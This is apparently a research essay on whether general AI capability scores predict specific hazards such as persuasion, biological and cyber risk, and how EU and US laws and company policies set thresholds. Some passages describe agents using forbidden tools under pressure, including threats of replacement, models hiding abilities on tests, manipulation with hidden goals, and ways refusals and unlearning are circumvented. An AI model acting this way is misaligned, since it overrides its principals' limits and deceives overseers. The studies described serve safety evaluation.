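Grok 3 took about twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ in their post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from compute alone. That rate is uncertain, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900. Even a 40-fold increase would take more than two and a half years if compute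 grew fourfold each year.

### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI presumably didn't update GPT-4o to make it better at politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody does try to make a model persuasive:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
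| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The reward model is a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it scored as most persuasive. Commercial models may have gained less from this because their candidate replies were more alike.

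The prompt had as much effect as the reward model did on open models, and it requires no training. Telling the model to use facts worked better than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology, appealing to the listener's moral values and starting by drawing out the listener's own views, did worse than that basic instruction. Personalisation, which many people fear most, never added more than a point.

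The reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's persuasiveness from about 6 points to about 9, matching or slightly exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about one-fiftieth as much as GPT-4o and well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, Hackenburg said that fine-tuning can make even tiny, publicly available models as persuasive as the biggest commercial systems.

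That claim needs a qualification, because the large model GPT-4o was also involved. Fine-tuning the models that wrote the replies had no significant effect, and the reward model that did help was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, which chose among the small model's replies. Someone who wanted to run the whole system on a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might work less well. The result still undermines a compute threshold, because neither the small model's FLOP count nor its general score would show that it had been paired with a reward model trained for persuasion.

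### More claims, more errors

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

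The extra claims were less accurate. An automated checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. It rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of packing a conversation with information. They still matter for judging harm, because one of two equally persuasive models could leave people much worse informed. Among open models with the same fine-tuning, larger ones were reliably more accurate, but in one experiment GPT-4.5 was about as inaccurate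 as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### Against human experts

If persuasion depends on producing claims quickly, a model should beat even skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000.

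| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It didn't improve their results significantly.

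Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models went from leading the coached debaters to tying with them. So at least in text, models beat experts largely because they write faster. Small models write fast too, so beating a human expert at persuasion may not require a high general score.

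In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues first reported in June 2026 that Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. Outperforming professional fundraisers is a clear milestone, but it doesn't mark the point where persuasion becomes dangerous, because professional fundraisers aren't dangerous.

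### Do stronger models persuade better?

Hackenburg and colleagues used six models across the attitude experiments: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive and was also among the newest and most capable of the six. Its lead could be due to general ability or to something specific to Claude.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The study compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 in between. A human-made campaign video raised it by 13.5.

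Grok 4 did well on general tests. xAI reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, about double the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Analysts at the investment firm Bridgewater had called Gemini 3's release the largest jump in performance for more than half a year.

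The differences between models are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude's lead over Grok on immigration was 3.6 points, with a standard error of up to 1.9, even with nearly 13,000 participants. The evidence that Claude ranks first is stronger than the evidence for any single gap, because Claude came first on both issues and in both experiments. The order also depends on the prompt. The instruction to use facts, which worked well in the British experiments, cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 while slightly helping the other three models.

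Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, mainly because all the newer models did better than campaign advertisements, while a similar earlier study had found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign advertisements. That suggests that models have improved, but newer models also have different post-training, so the comparison can't show that general ability was the cause. If it were the main cause, the ranking within each experiment should also follow general ability more closely.

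General scale therefore explains why a very small model that can't stay on topic persuades nobody, and perhaps why frontier models become more persuasive by one point a year. It explains little about which leading model persuades best. Post-training, a selector trained for persuasion and a well-chosen prompt can each increase persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute does. A screening threshold low enough to flag Llama-3.1-8B would also flag nearly every commercial chatbot.

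A benchmark index might predict persuasive power better than compute does, because it reflects improvements from ordinary post-training. The scaling experiments related persuasion to parameters and compute, not to benchmark scores. Researchers could test the index fairly easily by comparing the published persuasion results with the ECI scores of the same models.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

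Some developers test for manipulation, a narrower category than persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, for example by inventing an urgent deadline. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements.

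In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, such as getting people to choose a riskier fund. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and gave the other no such instruction. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. On public policy, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, and the other did so in 8.8%. Counting those replies would have made the first version look more than three times as dangerous, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

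Results also varied by subject and country. On supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google's 2024 tests of Gemma 2, an earlier open model, also gave mixed results. A general score has one value per model, so it can't match a persuasive effect that changes with the topic and the audience. But Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model in this study, so their results can't show whether more capable models are better at manipulating people.

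Testing many models this way would take tens of thousands of participants. *CogManip* (2026) instead has GPT-4o play the user and judge the conversation, which allowed it to cover 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4. But a simulated user's responses don't establish whether a real user would have changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

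Other tests measure only whether a model attempts to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT and Claude models now do so less often on such topics, and that Gemini does so more often. Training a model to refuse can reduce the number of attempts, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less persuasive when somebody gets around the refusal.

### From surveys to elections and fraud

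None of these experiments produced a persuasion index like the Cyber ECI or SecureBio's index for biology. The ranking by Chen and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only seven models and two American issues. An index like the ECI compares models through the tests they share, which works because a maths problem is equally hard every time. But the difficulty of persuading people about immigration can change with the country, the sample and the week's news. A persuasion index would therefore need to repeatedly test old and new models side by side on new participants.

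It is also unclear how far the effects carry over to elections or fraud. Participants in these studies were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Reach can matter more than persuasive power. If one voter in a thousand talked politics with a chatbot for that long, and each moved by 12 points, the average across all voters would move by 0.012 points. An advertisement that reached half of the voters and moved each by 0.1 points would have about four times the effect.

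The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the changes in attitude had shrunk substantially, whether a model or a person had caused them. The effect on donations was no longer detectable a median of four and a half months after the conversation. This limits how much a single conversation can affect an election months away, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Fading matters less for fraud, because the victim has to believe the story only until the money is gone. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from handing over one's savings, and the donation experiment can't show whether a model that is good at persuading people to do the first would be good at persuading them to do the second.

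## Why can two models with the same general score differ in hazard?

Models of the same size and training compute can differ in how well they persuade people, as the two versions of GPT-4o did. Similar gaps can occur in biology and hacking. Some reflect a real difference in ability that comes from what the models learned. Others come from what the developer lets the model answer, what the model tends to do when it has a choice, or how evaluators tested it. These can change a hazard score without changing the model's ability.

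### Leaving dangerous text out

The cleanest evidence on training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for the others they removed text close to the knowledge a biological attacker would want. For the filtered model in the table below, they excluded every pretraining document that contained two or more of 6,178 suspicious terms, about 8% of documents. In a short final phase of training, they used a second program to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

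| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each of the first three tests. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed half of the model's advantage over guessing. When the model couldn't compare the options, filtering removed more than four-fifths of that advantage. The filtered model's average general score was slightly higher. Both models took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, and even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1%. Neither a compute threshold nor a general index could have distinguished the two models.

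These are small models, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to undo the filtering by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtering still held up well. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the models' hazard scores.

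Developers can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced both the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. Researchers still score new methods in much the same way. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, starts from a small open model and measures its accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The ideal result is a WMDP score no better than guessing and an unchanged MMLU score. The closer a method gets to this result, the less the general score predicts the hazardous one.

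But unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than it erases it. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections of this type with a few hundred steps of further training, whereas their own filtered models withstood 10,000. They also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but the same harmless Wikipedia training that had no effect on the filtered models quickly made it ineffective. Two copies of a model with equal general scores and equally low WMDP scores can therefore differ greatly in how quickly someone could make them dangerous.

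Filtering has a different weakness, because a filtered model can still use the missing facts when they are supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be more hazardous than its WMDP score suggests, although the user could also read the same pages without the model.

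### Further training in one domain

Specialisation works in the opposite direction. A developer trains a finished model further on text or practice tasks from one field. The model's score on a general index changes only if the index tests the skills that improved, and even then a gain on one test among dozens hardly affects the overall score.

A small side experiment in *Deep Ignorance* gives a harmless example of how unevenly further training can affect a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished, unfiltered model on about 99,000 exam-style questions to check that the test format wasn't lowering its scores. The questions added less than 0.01% to its training text.

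| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 51.9% | 61.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.6% | 45.6% |

One score rose by almost ten points, another fell by two, and the WMDP score rose while MMLU fell. A tiny amount of further training can therefore move two scores in opposite directions, although the experiment did not involve building a hazardous specialist, and the LAMBADA gain probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than any new knowledge. Intensive training on virology could similarly reduce a model's general ability a little, putting it below a screening trigger while increasing its hazard.

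In persuasion, a case closer to real harm, a reward model made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as GPT-4o without improving its mathematics or coding. Claude's lead in software engineering is probably a milder case of the same effect. A developer who wants a model that is good at finding software flaws, perhaps for defence, could deliberately create a similar gap between hacking skill and general capability.

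### What users can get out of a model

Most people use a model through a service that refuses some requests. The refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter on the text going in and out. Either kind limits what the user gets but may leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Anthropic has released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. The two should score the same on a general test that triggers no refusals, though their users can get quite different help.

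Models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's refusal benchmark, tested 52 models on 398 questions that they should not answer for ordinary users and 144 that they should, asking each question ten times. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Even within one family the gaps were large, as Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%.

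The rates also changed within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again in July 2026:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four answered harmless questions about as often as before. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from the service around the model, compared with none in the first test, so Google had probably added a filter without changing the model. A general score for "Gemini 3.1 Pro" from the spring would still have been correct in July, but users' access to dangerous information had changed a lot.

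Refusals can even make a hazard appear to shrink as general ability grows. Newer closed models tend to refuse more. Google's models refused about one in ten dangerous questions in the 2.5 series and about half in the 3 series. Suppose an older model knows the answers to 50% of the questions on a hazard test and refuses 10% of them, while a newer, more capable one knows 70% and refuses half. If refusals count as wrong answers and fall evenly across the questions, the older model scores 45% and the newer one 35%, so hazard seems to fall with ability. Leaving out the refused questions would recover the 50% and 70%, but only if those questions were no harder than the rest. Testing a version without safeguards is better, but it usually requires the developer's cooperation.

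A model that often refuses dangerous questions may be less useful to an attacker than a somewhat weaker model that answers them. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 dangerous questions in *BioTIER*. But *BioTIER* doesn't check whether the answers were right, so 379 is an upper limit on the number of useful answers. The questions were also asked directly, without any attempt to trick the models, so a determined user might get more out of the models that often refuse.

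### What a model is inclined to do

When a person asks a model for help with an attack, the model's own tendencies matter mainly because they affect how likely it is to refuse. They matter more when the model works as an agent and can choose a harmful action itself, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests this kind of inclination in simulated workplaces. An agent gets a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one that the instructions forbid as harmful. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, money or its own replacement. Its score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool. OpenAI's o3 did so in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%.

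Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with ratings from LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety (100 minus the percentage above) was only about 0.10. They conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from safety, but twelve models are too few to support so strong a claim. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.64, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The differences between individual models are more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had high ratings, but Claude used the forbidden tool in 12.2% of scenarios, less than a sixth as often as Gemini.

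*PropensityBench* measures whether a model chooses to use a forbidden tool, not whether it could carry out the harmful act. The tool is a simulation that needs no input, so an agent can "make" a pathogen by calling a function. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the high correlations between general ability and hazardous knowledge. A model's rate of forbidden tool use also varies with the tool's name and the domain. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. With the original names, its rate was 4.3% in biology scenarios and 31.3% in cyber scenarios.

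A single number doesn't adequately summarize a model's scores across different safety tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for shared dimensions in the 134 models with complete data. One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. The three are how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and what the researchers call contextual harm, which covers two further tests of harmful requests.

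Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (0.01). Strictness also has a drawback, because models that did well on two of the main refusal tests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. In an average of all eight benchmarks, these opposing scores would partly cancel out. The benchmarks measure models' answers to questions, so a high score on all three dimensions would not show how capable a model is in virology or hacking, or how it would behave as an agent under pressure.

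A model's inclinations can also distort tests of its ability if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by instructing models to be especially cautious on some questions. They detected at least 80% of these cases by looking for answers that didn't fit the model's usual pattern, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that hid its abilities on its own initiative might be harder to catch.

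### The same model, tested differently

The choice of test can change a hazard score more than filtering does, even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. O'Brien and colleagues found that many of WMDP's biology questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all picked the right option on about a third of the questions without seeing the question. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full test, 43.2% after they removed the questions that could be guessed in these ways, and 36.3% when it couldn't compare the options. The filtered model scored 41.2% on the full test. Comparing that with the unfiltered model's 36.3%, which came from a different version of the test, would wrongly suggest that filtering had made the model more dangerous.

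The giveaways may also explain part of the high correlation between WMDP and general ability in the 2024 comparison. A model that is good at exams will pick up on giveaways in any subject, so both scores would rise even if its knowledge of pathogens didn't.

Tools can also change how hazardous a model is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes CRISPR-GPT, a system that connects a language model to planning steps and gene-editing software. Junior researchers used it to complete successful gene-editing experiments. According to the review, such a set-up can make a system more capable than the bare model and can produce help that the bare model would have refused to give. A general score for the bare model can't reflect either effect.

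Running time and repeated attempts have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 solved the last of AISI's longest hacking tasks only after AISI lifted the token limit. Repetition also weakens safeguards. If a model refuses a question nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. In *BioTIER*, there were 10 questions that every model refused at least seven times out of ten, but only 4 that every model refused every time.

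Researchers who compare a general score with a hazard score need to report the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, how refusals were scored, which tools the model had, and how many attempts and how much running time it was allowed. If these differ between two models, the gap between their hazard scores may come entirely from how they were tested.

### How much does deliberate removal matter?

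Good evidence shows that most models still follow the general trend when nobody has deliberately removed their knowledge, at least on tests of knowledge. A defender of general scores could add that such removal is rare. Removal also leads only to false alarms, in which a filtered model gets a biological evaluation it didn't need. Specialisation is the bigger problem because it leads to missed hazards, and anyone with a downloadable model and suitable data can attempt it.

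It is far from clear that few developers remove dangerous text from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Filtering also requires few enough resources that it could become routine. If it does, the trend relating general scores to hazard will be based on filtered models, and a regulator who relies on it will underestimate the hazard of the first model from a developer who leaves the dangerous text in.

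## Which indicators trigger duties in laws and company frameworks?

The EU AI Act uses a general indicator, training compute, to decide which models need close attention, and only then requires developers to examine what those models can do in particular domains. Two general-purpose models trained with the same amount of compute therefore start with the same legal status, even if one developer removed dangerous biology from the training data and the other did not. American state laws work in much the same way, but the leading companies now rely mainly on separate thresholds for each domain.

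### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has this status if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, rather than by a particular level of danger.

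Comparing every new model with the frontier would take a lot of work, so the Act has a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that this model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
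3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its status.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

The duty to notify can arise before the model exists. The developer in the section on compute, whose planned run would just exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, has two weeks to notify once it settles that plan.

The Commission's guidelines let a developer contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Since the Act compares those capabilities with those of the most advanced models, a developer would probably cite general benchmark results that put its model well behind the leaders. It would then be using one general indicator, benchmark performance, to contest another, training compute. This argument gets easier every year for a model just above 10²⁵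 FLOP, because the threshold is fixed and the leading models keep improving. A low virology score alone would be weaker evidence, since the same model might be excellent at hacking.

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The benchmark criterion includes how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. Under the reach criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

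None of the criteria mentions pathogens, hacking or persuasion. Those on autonomy and tools are the most closely related, because both matter a lot for hacking. Designation could still cover some models that a compute threshold misses, such as a small model distilled from a much stronger one. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

It is unclear how soon the Commission will use this power. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave low priority to further rules on the designation criteria. The Commission can still designate models under the existing annex, but developers have little idea how it would weigh 10,000 business users against, say, an unusually high benchmark score.

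The compute threshold is also still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute predicts generality and capabilities better than it predicts systemic risk.

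### What a covered developer has to do

Once a model legally counts as having systemic risk, its general score matters much less. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, and can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that it does so. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to writing a safety framework, which they must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the EU AI Act.

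The developer then examines particular risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these must always include the four named in the Code: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each one, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also look for other risks its model might pose, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

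Under the Code, each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. Its framework must describe and justify its risk tiers and outline the safeguards each tier requires. For every risk with tiers, the developer must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has already reached, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution. A general index could help with this estimate because it is reasonably useful for forecasting, but the developer would also need to know how the index relates to the specific risk domain.

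Developers can also use compute to schedule tests. The Code calls for quick evaluations at suitable points during a model's life, and suggests defining those points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or run-time compute. For instance, a developer could run an automated hacking test each time the compute used in a training run doubles. A worrying result would lead to a broader assessment, even if the model's general score was ordinary.

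The two models from the start of the section begin to differ here. If both took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both developers have to notify the Commission and assess biological risk. The developer who filtered the training data may find that the model needs few further safeguards in biology, while the other may have to block dangerous requests and guard the model more closely against theft. A developer that gets this wrong can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

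### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to developers of the largest models. Latham & Watkins describes the threshold definitions in all three laws as materially identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their definitions of catastrophic risk the same way.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue for the heavier duties | Domains in the definition of harm | Status in December 2026 |
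|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain other crimes; loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | The same | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

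Davis Wright Tremaine gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the Illinois law as a whole, but Akerman says its core requirements start a year later.

The states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's. GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. All three states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can cross the threshold through reasoning training.

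The revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue, exempts small firms from the more onerous duties. It depends on the company's revenue and not on what its model can do, so a start-up that trained an exceptionally dangerous model would have fewer duties than a large company with a safer one, provided both models exceeded 10²⁶ training operations.

Specialised biological models probably fall outside these laws, however much compute they use. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, applies to models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that reads and writes only DNA doesn't fit that description well.

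A catastrophic risk under these laws is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon, whereas its cyber part covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

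Under a literal reading, the definition covers a terrorist who gets detailed advice on a pathogen from a model, but it might not cover a criminal who personally directs a model through an attack on a hospital network. A developer would therefore want to know about uplift when assessing biological risk, and about how much the model can do alone when assessing cyber risk. The definition includes fraud that the model commits unsupervised, but it doesn't mention persuasion or include political manipulation.

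None of the states has set a virology or hacking score that counts as dangerous. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish a framework stating its thresholds for identifying potentially catastrophic capabilities and the safeguards it applies. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Illinois is the first state to also require independent audits, though the auditors will work with thresholds the developer chose.

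Congress doesn't seem to have passed a comparable federal law as of December 2026, but Illinois has prepared for one. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency will list any federal rules that are equivalent or stricter, so that developers can meet certain state requirements by complying with them.

### From effective compute to domain thresholds

The states could leave capability thresholds to developers because the largest developers had already set some. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

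The earliest company frameworks used a general indicator, effective compute, to decide when to test. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required dangerous-capability tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, set the interval at a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for a sixfold rise.

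How often this leads to a test depends on the pace of progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the time between tests is:

twofold rise: 12 months × ln(2) / ln(12) ≈ 3.3 months

fourfold rise: 12 months × ln(4) / ln(12) ≈ 6.7 months

sixfold rise: 12 months × ln(6) / ln(12) ≈ 8.7 months

At that pace, Anthropic's three-month limit would usually have triggered the tests before effective compute did.

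Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, test results determined which safeguards a model needed. The company could release a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had added the stronger safeguards required at the next level.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. In October 2024, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this safety margin, because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic couldn't turn a rise in a general measure into a reliable warning for that domain, and a regulator with only a public index would find this harder.

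Anthropic (2026) announced a full rewrite of the policy in February. The original had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. The latest version found, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and lists four thresholds:

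- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19.
- Organisations rely so heavily on a model, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
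- A model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking or persuasion, but it lets the company take further precautions whenever it wants. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although no cyber threshold required it to.

General capability still has two roles in Anthropic's policy. The company publishes an additional risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The policy gives no numerical definition of "significantly". A general measure can also help determine whether a model has reached the research threshold, because one way to reach it is for overall AI capabilities to advance at twice the previous rate, if automated research is a plausible cause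 of much of the increase.

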